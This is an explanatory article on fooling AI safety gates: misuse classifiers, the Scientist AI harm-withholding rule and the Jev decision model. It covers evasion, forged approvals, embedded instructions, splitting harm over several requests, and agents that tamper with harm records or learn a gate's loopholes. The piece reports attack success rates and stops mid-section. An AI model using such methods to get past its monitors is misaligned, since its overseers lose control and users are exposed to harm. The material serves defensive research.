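# Adversarial manipulation of AI harm estimators and misuse classifiers

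## How the two kinds of gate work, and who tries to fool them

Companies that run large language models usually put a check between the model and the people or systems it serves. The check may examine a user's request, the model's draft answer, or an action an AI agent is about to take, such as sending an email or running a command. It then lets the item through, holds it back, or sends it to a person for review. Any such check is a *gate*, whatever technology it uses.

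A *misuse classifier* is a learned model that developers train on labelled examples to mark requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic uses with its Claude models. A *harm estimator* is a learned model that returns the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer or carries out an action. Harm estimators are much rarer. The most prominent proposal for one is Scientist AI, a design for an AI that predicts but does not act, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where he is scientific director.

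Both kinds of gate are neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade that people can construct inputs that such networks get wrong. Nearly all the evidence about these attacks on language systems comes from chatbots and classifiers. How far it applies to a model that states an explicit probability of harm depends on what the two kinds of gate share internally.

### One request through three systems

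Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products should never be mixed. The request is harmless, since the labels on the bottles answer it, but it shares many words with requests about making toxic gas. That makes it a fair test of what each system responds to.

A chatbot with no gate can still decline certain kinds of request because its developers have fine-tuned it on example conversations and ratings. This learned habit is called a *trained refusal*. When the model receives a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word, and its reply begins with either a list of products or an apology. None of these probabilities is an estimate of harm that an engineer could log or set a limit on, so a developer who finds the model too strict has to rewrite its instructions or train it again.

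A misuse classifier is a second model, usually a smaller one, that reads the question before the chatbot does or reads the draft answer afterwards. It computes a *score* for "forbidden", say 0.12 for the cleaning question, and the operator's software compares that score with a threshold, say 0.5, to reach a *verdict* of pass, review or block. Here the score is below the threshold, so the question passes. Some products show the operator only a label such as "safe", but they still use a score and a threshold, even if that just means picking whichever label scores higher.

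A newer design makes the score visible. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, is a *typed decision model*, which writes no text and returns a probability for each answer to questions that the developer has fixed in advance. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it under attack with classifiers and with LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to grade an input. The moderation test used the setup that the vendor recommends. Jev would receive the cleaning question together with four yes/no questions (is this an attempt to talk the model out of its rules, a harmful request, a request for medical advice, a sign of self-harm?) and one question that grades severity. A probability of 0.70 or more on a hazard blocks the message or, for self-harm, leads to a support path. A probability from 0.35 up to 0.70 sends the message to human review, unless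 the severity grade is 2 or higher, in which case the message is blocked. If Jev returned 0.41 for "harmful request" and a severity grade below 2, the cleaning question would go to a human reviewer.

A misuse classifier scores the text, roughly by how much it resembles the forbidden examples, while a harm estimator predicts what happens in the world after an answer is released. For example, someone who learns which products not to mix is a little less likely to mix them and cause an accidental poisoning. A good estimator would therefore give a slightly lower probability of poisoning if the answer is released than if it is withheld, and the question would pass easily even if it used words associated with poisons.

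That is an advantage on harmless requests. But in both the classifier and the estimator, a network computes a number from the text, and a line of code compares that number with a threshold. Anyone who can push the number across the threshold gets the verdict they want, whether the number stands for "resembles forbidden text" or "causes harm".

### The Scientist AI withholding rule

The neural network at the centre of Scientist AI, the *Predictor*, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. A user's question has to become a statement first, so the cleaning question turns into something like "mixing product A with product B gives off a poisonous gas". Ordinary program code around the Predictor, the *scaffold*, then makes three calls:

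1. It obtains *q*, the probability that the user's statement is true.
2. It obtains the probability of a harm *H*, which the designers have specified, supposing that the user receives *q*.
3. It obtains the probability of *H* supposing that the user receives no prediction at all.

The same network supplies all three numbers, so an error in the Predictor can affect the answer and the check on the answer alike.

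Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, state the rule that follows: withhold the answer when releasing it raises the predicted log-odds of harm, relative to abstaining, by at least α. The *log-odds* of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up; "logit" is the name of the function. In symbols, the scaffold returns "noprediction" when

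$$\operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = \text{noprediction})\big) \ge \alpha .$$

Here *Q* is the Predictor, *y* is the statement in question, *x* is its context, and *c* is the wider context of the deployment, which can include earlier queries. The tilde marks the system's actual output. The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means that the estimate covers what releasing the answer would cause, not what tends to accompany such answers.

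Suppose the Predictor estimates a 1% probability of harm if the system abstains and a 3% probability if it releases the answer, and the operator has set α = 1.

$$\ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -3.48 - (-4.60) = 1.12 \ge 1$$

The system withholds the answer because releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by 3.06. With α = 1, the system tolerates only multipliers below *e*, about 2.72.

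The score exceeds the threshold by only 0.12. With a release estimate of 2.6% instead of 3%, the system would have released the answer. The rule subtracts the abstention estimate from the release estimate, so raising the abstention estimate from 1% to 1.2% would also have released it. An attacker can try to raise that estimate by arguing that the harm will happen anyway. A classifier with a single score has no equivalent estimate, so the harm estimator has a slightly larger attack surface here.

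In log-odds, a rise from 40% to 42%, the same two percentage points, adds only 0.08 and passes easily, while a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 adds 1.10 and blocks the answer. For rare and catastrophic harms, the verdict therefore depends on the ratio of two very small numbers, which a network probably has the least data to estimate. To keep log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues clip every probability to a range between some small ε and 1−ε. If both estimates fall below ε, clipping makes them equal and the answer goes out, so ε is a safety setting as well as a numerical convenience.

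Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied an earlier, simpler rule, in which a guardrail rejects an action when its predicted probability of harm exceeds a fixed limit *C*. The answer in the example would pass with *C* at 5% but not at 2%. The newer rule counts only the harm an answer adds, so a high background risk does not block every answer. But it assumes that silence is the safe default, which is wrong when someone has already mixed the two products and wants to know what to do. The 2026 paper leaves such situations to a separate analysis.

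Both rules also judge one release at a time, so they can miss risk that builds up over many releases. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, if each of 25 actions carries a 10% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 93%. The 2026 paper therefore adds a second limit for the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every release under α does not guarantee staying under this overall limit, so someone has to check that the limit holds or assume it does. A user who spreads a request over many innocuous-looking questions is exploiting this lack of a guarantee.

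### The exact posterior and the network that stands in for it

Much of the appeal of Scientist AI is that it aims at a precisely defined quantity. A prior assigns a probability to every theory of how the world works before any data come in. Conditioning the prior on a dataset by Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, which the 2026 paper writes as *P*ₙ = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ). Once the prior and the data are fixed, the posterior probability of harm from releasing a given answer is a definite number, though it may be wrong about the world if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

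Nobody can compute *P*ₙ for questions of any interest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an example about wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but harder to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet. The second question requires adding up all the other possible causes (snow, sleet, a sprinkler) and every combination of circumstances the question leaves unstated, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The paper proposes training a neural network once, at great expense, to give fast approximate answers to any such question afterwards. That network is *Q* in the formula above, and operators always deploy *Q* rather than *P*ₙ.

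This distinction matters for attacks because rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves the posterior unchanged but may change the network's estimate. The 2025 paper compares a network's immediate output to human snap judgement, which is often incoherent and open to manipulation. It recommends that when the estimate is uncertain, the operator put a confidence interval around it and use a more conservative threshold. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that after any finite amount of training, the network may still be overconfident on some queries that are rare in ordinary use. Their rarity gives some protection against accidents, but much less against someone looking for them.

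The experiments so far have not tested how well an approximating network would hold up against attempts to fool it. In the 2024 paper, an agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and a reward above a certain level counted as an explosion. Ten binary digits allow only 1,024 candidate theories, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly, so the guardrails in that test used no approximating network.

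The first harm estimators in service may differ considerably from the ideal. As a short-term measure, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models to estimate risk and generate short explanations, then replacing them later with a purpose-built Scientist AI. A harm estimator adapted from an existing language model would share its architecture and much of its training with the systems that attackers already practise on.

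### What makes an input adversarial

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has chosen to move the gate's score to the wrong side of the threshold without changing what the score should measure. Suppose a gate has a threshold of 0.70 and blocks a dangerous request that scores 0.80. An attacker rewords the request or adds some text, and the score drops to 0.65. If the resulting answer would do as much damage as before, the attacker has found an error in the gate. The error can be rare, because the attacker can try many variants and keep the one that works, whereas an honest user would only find it by chance.

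A score can be right to change when text is added to a request. If a user truthfully says she is a pharmacist, the actual probability of harm may be lower, and the estimate should fall. If the claim might be a lie, the estimate should fall by less. Sometimes the addition changes what the user is asking for. One attack that Li and colleagues tried adds a sentence asking only why someone might make the harmful request, and they concede that letting such a message pass is not necessarily a mistake. A reported success rate may therefore overstate how well an attack works if some of the altered inputs were no longer harmful.

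Bengio raised this problem when he first proposed bounds on the probability of harm. The sixth and last open problem in the 2024 paper is that a learned predictor will be imperfect, and that neural networks that estimate probabilities are subject to adversarial attacks. In the accompanying blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio repeats the point and also warns that the agent whose actions the estimator scores may have learned the estimator's loopholes during its own training.

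An agent can learn to exploit a gate's loopholes without planning to. Suppose developers train an agent by rewarding finished tasks, and the gate filters its proposals during that training. Blocked proposals don't finish tasks, so they receive no reward. The proposals that get through include some that are safe and some whose risk the gate underestimates, and training reinforces both. If the underestimated ones finish tasks faster, training favours them, and after enough rounds the agent's habits adapt to the gate's errors.

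The 2025 paper describes another loophole, in which a query is built on a far-fetched premise. A conditional probability is undefined when its premise has probability zero and numerically unstable when the premise is very improbable, so the resulting harm estimate can mean very little. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject queries whose premise has a probability below a small threshold, especially when harm could result.

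These questions are still open. According to the 2026 paper, the Scientist AI architecture should have "partial robustness", but the paper's safety theorem doesn't cover adversarial queries or prompt injection. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise excludes deliberate human misuse and one-off honest mistakes.

### Attackers, access and goals

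The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, K0, the attacker sees only the verdict. At K1 the attacker also knows the questions put to the gate, which the study treats as the realistic default because TypeSafe publishes its recommended list. At K2 the attacker buys access to the gate, reads the scores and refines the attack offline before using it. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a million trial queries of a thousand tokens each would cost about $42, too little to deter an attacker. The owner of a private harm estimator could keep outsiders nearer to K0 by selling no access and not publishing the definition of harm.

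The same study separates four goals, and each has a version for harm estimators.

*Evasion* is the straightforward case, in which an attacker adds something to a harmful input so that the gate passes it instead of blocking it. To evade the Scientist AI rule, the attacker has to get the difference in log-odds below α.

*Steering to a chosen option* can happen when the gate picks from a list, for instance between finishing the user's task and carrying out an action an attacker has planted in a web page. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the gate switches to the attacker's option, not if that option merely becomes more probable. A harm estimator is vulnerable to this when the scaffold uses it to rank candidates. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold may prefer whichever of several consistent predictions has the lowest predicted harm. An attacker can also win such a ranking by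 making the alternatives look dangerous.

*Evasion with high reported confidence* gets around the safeguard, used by many operators, of sending uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer. The attacker wants the gate to give a wrong verdict with high confidence. In the tests on Jev, this goal is met when the verdict moves towards pass, even if only from block to review, while the model's stated confidence in its severity grade is at least 0.7. For an estimator with confidence intervals, the attacker needs both a low estimate and a narrow interval.

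An attacker can instead *flood reviewers with false alarms* by pushing ordinary traffic into review until the queue is full of harmless cases and the harmful ones get less attention. An over-cautious harm estimator would already fill part of the queue with harmless cases, even without an attack. The 2024 list of open problems has a separate entry for over-caution.

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | What the attacker sees | Likely goals |
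|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Their own messages, including claims about themselves and the way they split up a request | The verdict (K0); often the questions (K1); scores where access is for sale (K2) | Evasion, with high confidence if possible; flooding |
| Author of a document the system reads | The text of a web page, email, file or tool result | Often not even the verdict; public questions (K1); scores from purchased practice runs (K2) | Steering; evasion |
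| AI agent whose proposals the gate scores | The proposed actions and any explanation that comes with them; in bad cases the record of past harm | The verdict on each proposal (K0), over and over in training; the questions and scores if developers feed them back (K1–K2) | Evasion; steering between candidates |
| Someone who plants training data | Records from which the gate learns | Nothing of the finished gate when planting; later whatever any user sees (K0–K2) | Any of the four, for inputs still to come |

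The rows for the user and the document author follow the threat model in Li and colleagues, where the attacker controls only part of what the gate reads and cannot change the questions, criteria or thresholds. The document author is harder for an operator to deal with than the user, because the person using the system may be honest and not know that the page they asked it to summarise contains text meant to fool the gate.

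The agent differs from both in how much practice it gets, and it may also be able to tamper with the evidence the gate relies on. The 2024 paper compares two theories the gate could use. In the first, *H* means that harm has occurred, and in the second, that someone has recorded harm as having occurred. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of correct data can distinguish them. An agent that finds a way to cause harm without leaving a record would look safe under the second theory, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and acting on the more pessimistic one, provided that the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the record as a harm in itself.

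Someone who plants training data acts before the gate exists. The 2026 argument applies only if nobody has adversarially curated the training observations. That condition is reasonable for a theorem but hard to meet for a system that learns from very large collections of human text.

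## Work out which known attacks apply to a harm estimator

Researchers have published many attacks on chatbots and text classifiers but hardly any on harm estimators. Whether a known attack applies to a harm estimator depends on whether the estimator has the property that the attack exploits. Attacks that exploit errors in a learned function require only a neural network, so they apply to any estimator that uses one. Other attacks exploit a chat model's tendency to follow instructions, which a model that writes no text may lack.

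A system can resist common embedded instructions and still be vulnerable to inputs optimised against it. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found that common embedded instructions changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 paired tests, but optimised inputs flipped its answers on 43% of the documents not used in the optimisation.

Applied to six well-known attacks, the test gives these answers:

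| Attack | What it depends on | Does it carry over to a harm estimator? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised inputs, which an automatic search finds | Errors in the learned function | Yes, to any neural gate |
| Disguised wording, such as translation or encoding | Errors on unusual forms of a familiar request | Yes, though the disguise may itself be evidence of bad intent |
| Embedded instructions | A habit of following text in the input | In part, depending on what the developers built the estimator from |
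| Misleading context, such as a bad argument or a soothing description | Errors in weighing arguments, or belief in false claims | Yes |
| Forged approvals | Trust in a record that the attacker can write | Yes, even to a perfect Bayesian |
| Harm split over several requests | A gate that judges each request alone | Yes, unless the system also limits the total risk |

### Network error and false evidence

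Suppose an attacker changes an input from *x* to *x*′ and the estimated probability of harm falls. Write η(*x*) for the network's error on input *x*, meaning the gap in log-odds between its estimate *Q* and the exact posterior *P*ₙ. The change in the estimate then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid x') - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid x) = \big[\operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid x') - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid x)\big] + \big[\eta(x') - \eta(x)\big]$$

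The first bracket covers *evidence*. False evidence would move even an estimator that computed the posterior exactly. The second bracket is *network error*, where the attacker has found an input on which the network departs further from the posterior. A string of nonsense at the end of a request should barely affect the posterior, so nearly all of its effect is network error.

To see how false evidence works, take 1,000 requests for the same piece of information, of which 200 come from attackers who will cause harm if they get it. The odds of harm are 1:4, or 20%. Now suppose that 60% of the honest users say they work in a pharmacy, and that 10% of the attackers say so too. The claim is six times likelier from an honest user, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the two rates:

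$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.10}{0.60} = \frac{1}{24}$$

Odds of 1:24 are a probability of 4%. Counting the users gives the same result, since 480 honest users and 20 attackers make the claim, and 20 out of 500 is 4%. An estimator that reports 4% is correct, even though the 20 attackers are lying to it.

Attackers learn which claims work, and they can easily copy this one. When 30% of attackers make it, the odds rise to 1:8, or about 11%. When 60% make it, the likelihood ratio is 1, the claim carries no information, and the estimate should return to 20%. But an estimator whose data all predate the copying will still output 4%, a fifth of the true figure. Its network may match the posterior for those data exactly, so a larger network or longer training on the same data would not help. The estimator needs recent data on what attackers write, or a prior that allows for copying. LawZero's plan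 to keep people's claims separate from facts in the training data addresses the same weakness.

The Scientist AI withholding rule protects against this lie in some cases, because it compares releasing the answer with abstaining. Suppose, more realistically, that a malicious user has a 1% chance of causing harm without the answer and a 3% chance with it, while honest users cause none. If 20% of users are malicious, the estimated risk is 0.2% without the answer and 0.6% with it. If the pharmacy claim lowers the malicious share to 4%, the estimates fall to 0.04% and 0.12%. Releasing the answer triples the risk either way, so with α = 1 the system withholds it from real and fake pharmacists alike. But a small background risk can remove this protection. If unrelated causes add 0.02 percentage points to every estimate, the difference in log-odds is 1.04 without the claim and 0.85 with it, so the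 system now releases the answer to users who make the claim.

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send and nobody can verify it. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) points out that a rational receiver ignores such a message when the sender's interests conflict sharply enough with the receiver's. Its definition of manipulation starts from a different requirement of rational choice, that equivalent descriptions of a case should lead to the same decision. Under this definition, a change of decision is legitimate only if it traces back to new facts from a source with the authority to supply them, and any other change is manipulation.

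Wang and colleagues had 125 successes of an earlier attack on Jev independently checked, and the check found new facts about the case in 99 of them. If those facts had been true, the changed decisions might have been correct. The team then restricted outside comments to reinterpreting or arguing from facts already in the record. These comments still flipped 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions across three benchmarks, after at most 100 trial queries per item, and 47% to 67% on five other models. A perfect Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from the record, and an argument that adds no facts should not change its decision, so these flips almost entirely measure network error.

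The definition is too strict for a harm estimator because it counts as manipulation every change that an unauthorised source causes, even when the source is right. If a stranger emails a company's AI agent to warn that a shipment is contaminated, the estimated harm from sending it out should rise by an amount that depends on how often such warnings are true.

### Optimised inputs

An attacker who searches for inputs that the estimator misjudges doesn't need it to follow instructions, and doesn't need a plausible story. The network learned from a finite number of examples and interpolates between them, and the attacker looks for inputs where the interpolation is wrong, whatever the output number represents.

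The measured success rate of these attacks depends on which edits are counted. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, edited the characters, words and sentences of inputs to Jev, along with the readings in tasks that used sensor data. At least one edit changed the answer on 69.7% of the questions Jev had answered correctly. The rate fell to 36.6% when they counted only edits after which two other language models both still found the original answer. Nearly half of the apparent successes may therefore have come from edits that damaged the question rather than fooled Jev.

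*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures for similar edits. Replacing words with synonyms flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, rephrasing a sentence flipped 8.0%, and editing characters flipped 24.1%. Some of the gap comes from how the results were counted. Lan and colleagues counted a question as lost if any of several methods worked, while *JevAdvBench* reports each method separately. Lan and colleagues' count is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can try every method and keep what works.

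Lan and colleagues also sent the inputs they had built against Jev, unchanged, to five other decision models. Between 12.5% and 22.5% of those models' correct answers changed after the same checks. An attacker who cannot query a private harm estimator could therefore build inputs against a similar public model instead, though with a lower success rate.

### Embedded instructions

An embedded instruction is an instruction in a document, email or tool result to do something the model's operator did not ask for. Chat models are vulnerable because their developers train them to follow instructions in text. A model that returns probabilities for fixed questions cannot carry out an arbitrary instruction, but the instruction may still shift the probabilities.

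*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) measured the shift on 510 cases from InjecAgent, a public benchmark of attacks on AI agents that use tools. The cases pair each of 30 attacker goals with each of 17 user tasks. Jev received the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the latest tool result, and chose whether to finish the task, repeat the previous tool call or call the tool the attacker wanted. The attacker could write only in one slot of the tool result. Without an attack, Jev chose a safe action in all 510 cases.

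The embedded instruction raised the average probability of the attacker's tool by 0.043, but Jev chose that tool in only nine cases, or 1.8%. The benchmark also has a stronger version, which adds a phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The phrase makes the attack more effective against some chat-based agents, but it weakened the attack against Jev, where the average rise was only 0.009 and no choices changed. When Wu and Lim tested the parts of the phrase separately, the order to disregard earlier instructions lowered the target's probability by 0.032 and a marker of importance lowered it by 0.006.

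They also tried introducing the planted text as directly related to the rest of the tool result. Compared with a neutral introduction, this raised the target's probability by 0.003, far below the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest effect of practical interest. Every changed choice in this test came from a single goal out of the thirty, one about emergency dispatch. A reported emergency is a reason to act as well as an order, so these few successes may be partly due to false evidence.

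Jev's lack of text output may not explain its low rate. Li and colleagues gave a two-option version of the same choice to five LLM judges, which do write text, and none of them picked the attacker's action more than 1% of the time either. Jev's probability for that action rose by 0.064, more than four times the largest rise for any judge. The low rate may instead reflect easy cases. In 468 of the 510, a wide margin separated the safe actions from the attacker's, and the planted text sat inside a longer tool result. The attack succeeded in only one of those 468 cases, even after Wu and Lim refined it with an adaptive search.

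Jev was much more vulnerable in other tests. Lan and colleagues embedded instructions that named a specific wrong answer to the developer's question, whereas InjecAgent uses instructions to take an action. For 46.3% of the questions Jev had answered correctly, at least one of four fixed wordings changed the answer. Liu and colleagues had seen no changes from fixed wordings on their own documents. The difference probably comes from the tasks, because both teams used instructions that named an answer. After the adaptive search by Hu and colleagues, two kinds of command flipped 92% and 86% of Jev's correct decisions, while only 0.17% of answers were wrong when the unaltered questions were repeated.

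Hu and colleagues also sent the same inputs to eight open decision models, two of which compare texts by similarity and follow no instructions. Commands changed 44% and 49% of those two models' correct decisions, against 59% to 84% for the other six. Following instructions therefore makes a model more vulnerable, but commands can work without it, presumably because their words shift a similarity score as any other words would. The two similarity models were also right on only about half of the unaltered questions. When the attacker added answer options that were almost correct, these two models chose wrongly 84% and 61% of the time, compared with 8% for Jev.

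A harm estimator adapted from an existing language model will probably keep some of that model's tendency to follow instructions. One trained from scratch to predict could be less prone to this, but the results for the similarity models suggest that its other weaknesses need measuring too. Another example is GLiNER2.5-Decide, a small classifier tested by Lan and colleagues. Of the 30 models in their final test, it made the fewest errors on edited text (11.4%), but it gave the attacker's chosen answer for 55.3% of embedded instructions.

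### Eight systems under the same attacks

Studies use different questions and count results differently, so it is hard to tell whether a gate is robust or the test was easy. In an October 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues addressed this by sending the same attack text to Jev, five LLM judges and two purpose-built classifiers. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The classifiers were Meta's Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, and Prompt Guard 2, which looks for embedded instructions and attempts to get a model to ignore its rules. The team tried fifty attack variants and made 64,478 calls.

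There were four tasks. Three have a fairly explicit rule to check: moderating user requests, detecting embedded instructions in tool results, and choosing between the user's task and the attacker's. The fourth is spotting phishing emails, where no single cue settles the matter and a gate has to weigh the sender, the links, the urgency and the tone together. Each condition had 100 cases, apart from a few smaller experiments. Without any attack, the systems performed as follows (share of bad inputs caught / share of harmless inputs stopped):

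| System | Moderation | Embedded instructions | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% / 27% | 97% / 0% | 62% / 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% / 15% | 95% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% / 17% | 97% / 0% | 61% / 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% / 12% | 98% / 0% | 79% / 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% / 9% | 98% / 0% | 77% / 1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% / 12% | 98% / 0% | 81% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not tested | 30% / 9% | 52% / 10% |
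| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 16% / not reported | 64% / 5% | Not tested |

Prompt Guard 2 missed every embedded instruction at the threshold the other systems used, so its row shows results at a lower threshold. Jev caught harmful requests as well as the others did, but it also blocked more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Its verdicts were the most consistent, changing 1% of the time on repeated identical moderation requests, compared with roughly 5% to 9% for the LLM judges. If an attack changes a judge's verdicts only slightly, the change may therefore be due to chance.

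The results below are *attack success rates*, meaning the share of originally blocked inputs that a system let through after the attacker added the attack.

**Disguised wording** worked about equally well on Jev and the five LLM judges in the moderation test. Translating the harmful requests into Chinese got 8% to 14% of them through, with no reliable difference between systems. An early run had favored Jev (8%, against 23% to 38% for the judges), but the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests, and the gap disappeared once every request was properly translated. Four other disguises, which used encodings or altered characters, got 0% to 10% of requests past Jev. Padding a request with up to 16,000 tokens of harmless text worked at most 5% of the time on any system, although the cases that Li and colleagues had picked as close to the threshold turned out not to be close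 to it.

People seldom encode innocent questions, so the encoding should give a harm estimator extra evidence about the sender. An estimator that accounts for this could assign a higher probability of harm to an encoded request than to the same request in plain text. It can learn to do so only if its training data link encoded requests to what their senders later did.

**Misleading context** separated the systems more clearly. The most effective version on moderation was the framing mentioned earlier, which asks only why someone might make the harmful request. With this framing, GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the requests it had blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol 54%, the GLM judges 15% to 28%, and Jev 9%. Letting them through may be correct, because an answer that only explains people's reasons does little harm. Jev appears to score the harmful request inside the message, while the LLM judges score the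 answer that the message asks for. Li and colleagues did not check what an assistant would go on to write, so nobody knows how many of these requests would have led to harm.

On this point a harm estimator should behave more like the LLM judges, because its task is to predict what follows from an answer. Unless it sees the draft answer as well as the request, it has to guess whether the assistant will explain the reasons or end up giving the method. A high pass rate under this framing could therefore come from an accurate estimator or from one that the framing fools, and finding out which requires reading the answers.

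In tests by Hu and colleagues, a flawed argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions after a search. A third party's stated opinion or wish flipped 57.5%. A filter that detects commands would miss both attacks because neither contains one.

**Forged approvals** got some emails past Jev on a phishing task but no requests past it on a moderation task. Li and colleagues added fields or blocks to the input which claimed that an earlier check had cleared the content. On phishing, Jev passed 19% of the emails it had previously flagged when one such forgery was added, 24% with another, and 29% with both. With both forgeries, GPT-6 Astra passed 33% of the emails it had flagged, and the GLM judges passed 8% to 11%. These samples are small. Jev had flagged 62 emails, so 29% is 18 of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 40%.

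Bayes' rule suggests one explanation for the split. Suppose that an "already checked" note divides the odds of a violation by six, like the pharmacy claim. If the content alone puts those odds at 99:1, they fall to 16.5:1, a 94% probability, and the gate still blocks. If the content puts them at 3:2, they fall to 1:4, a 20% probability, and the gate passes the email. A request for dangerous help is usually plain from its text, while a phishing email often isn't, so an outside opinion can more easily change the decision on the email. This explanation is consistent with the finding that forged fields stating a verdict on the email worked 10% to 24% of the time, while fields claiming only someone's authority worked 3% to 5%.

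Predicting whether an answer will cause harm resembles phishing detection more than moderation, because there is rarely a written rule to check and the estimator must combine many weak cues about the user, the answer and the world. The phishing results are therefore probably the better guide to a harm estimator, but they come from one collection of English emails.

A gate's purpose is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. The highest success rate in the comparison came from a short statement that gave the email a harmless purpose. It made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught without the statement, compared with 0% for Jev and at most 28% for any LLM judge. On the embedded-instruction task, the same sort of statement raised the share of attacks that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each classifier had learned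 to recognise. A model trained on many attacks that comment on the input is more likely to flag such a comment. Builders of harm estimators should expect similar surprises on inputs unlike the training data.

### Harm split over several requests

A user can break a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions without exploiting a network error or lying, because each estimate can equal the posterior and each answer can add little risk.

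Suppose that, under the log-odds rule with α = 1, ten answers in a row each add 0.5 to the log-odds of harm. Every one of them passes easily. At each step the abstention estimate already includes the effect of the earlier answers, because the system cannot take them back, so the rule measures only what the new answer adds. After ten answers the log-odds have risen by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. A risk that began at 1 in 10,000 has become about 1.5%.

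Even a perfect Bayesian at the centre of the system would not stop this. The scaffold has to add up what a user, or a group of users acting together, has already received. The experiments on Jev did not test how well that works, because Li and colleagues used single messages, and Wu and Lim stopped at the first decision after the agent had read the planted text.

### What Jev can show about a Bayesian estimator

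Of the systems that outsiders have attacked on any scale, Jev is the closest to a harm estimator, so it features heavily here. TypeSafe opened early access on 15 September 2026 and describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that TypeSafe has not made the architecture, training data or reward public. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) explains that Jev is trained to give probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true. The resemblance to Scientist AI therefore lies in the output, which is a probability instead of text, and in the aim of making that probability accurate.

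Attacks that succeed on Jev show that these two features are not enough to protect a gate. Hu and colleagues provide further evidence that the training is not enough. They compared two versions of an open decision model that differ only in an extra stage of reinforcement learning for calibration. Among the attacks that both versions were eligible for, the success rate was 45.7% for each version.

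We learn much less from attacks that fail on Jev. Jev answers a developer's question about a text. It is not a *world model*, which represents how events cause one another and can predict what would follow from an action. The central comparison in the Scientist AI rule is between what would happen if the user received an answer and what would happen if they did not, and the tests did not ask Jev to make it. In the near term, developers may adapt harm estimators from existing language models, so the results for GPT-6 Astra and the GLM judges could be as informative as those for Jev.

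Jev's probabilities also don't form a single posterior. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked about each label separately. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but on average they added up to 1.14. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should also add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.064, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open language model, did worse on the same pairs. Its sums were off by an average of 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first output token.

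For a Bayesian estimator, such gaps would be errors by definition, and an attacker who could influence how the scaffold phrases a question could choose the phrasing that gets the lower answer. Jev also reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, which is precise enough for moderating messages. For a rare catastrophe, however, the withholding rule has to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 3 in 100,000, and Jev would report the same number for both.

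## Decide how much the gate should reveal

A gate's operator decides who sees its score. Jev's customers receive a probability for every answer, other products return only a label, and chatbot users often see only a refusal. The choice matters most against *adaptive search*, in which an attacker queries the gate repeatedly and bases each new attempt on earlier results.

If a gate reveals its scores, attackers can use even blocked attempts to guide their search. Suppose a gate blocks requests that score 0.70 or higher, and a harmful request scores 0.93. The attacker changes a phrase, and the gate blocks the request again. If the attacker sees only verdicts, they learn only that this change was not enough. If they can see that the score fell to 0.86, they know the change is worth keeping and can look for another to add to it.

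### Counting the queries

A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a gate checks each request for 20 yes/no features, such as whether it names a poison or whether the sender gives a job title. Each feature that is present adds a fixed weight, positive or negative, to a baseline *b*:

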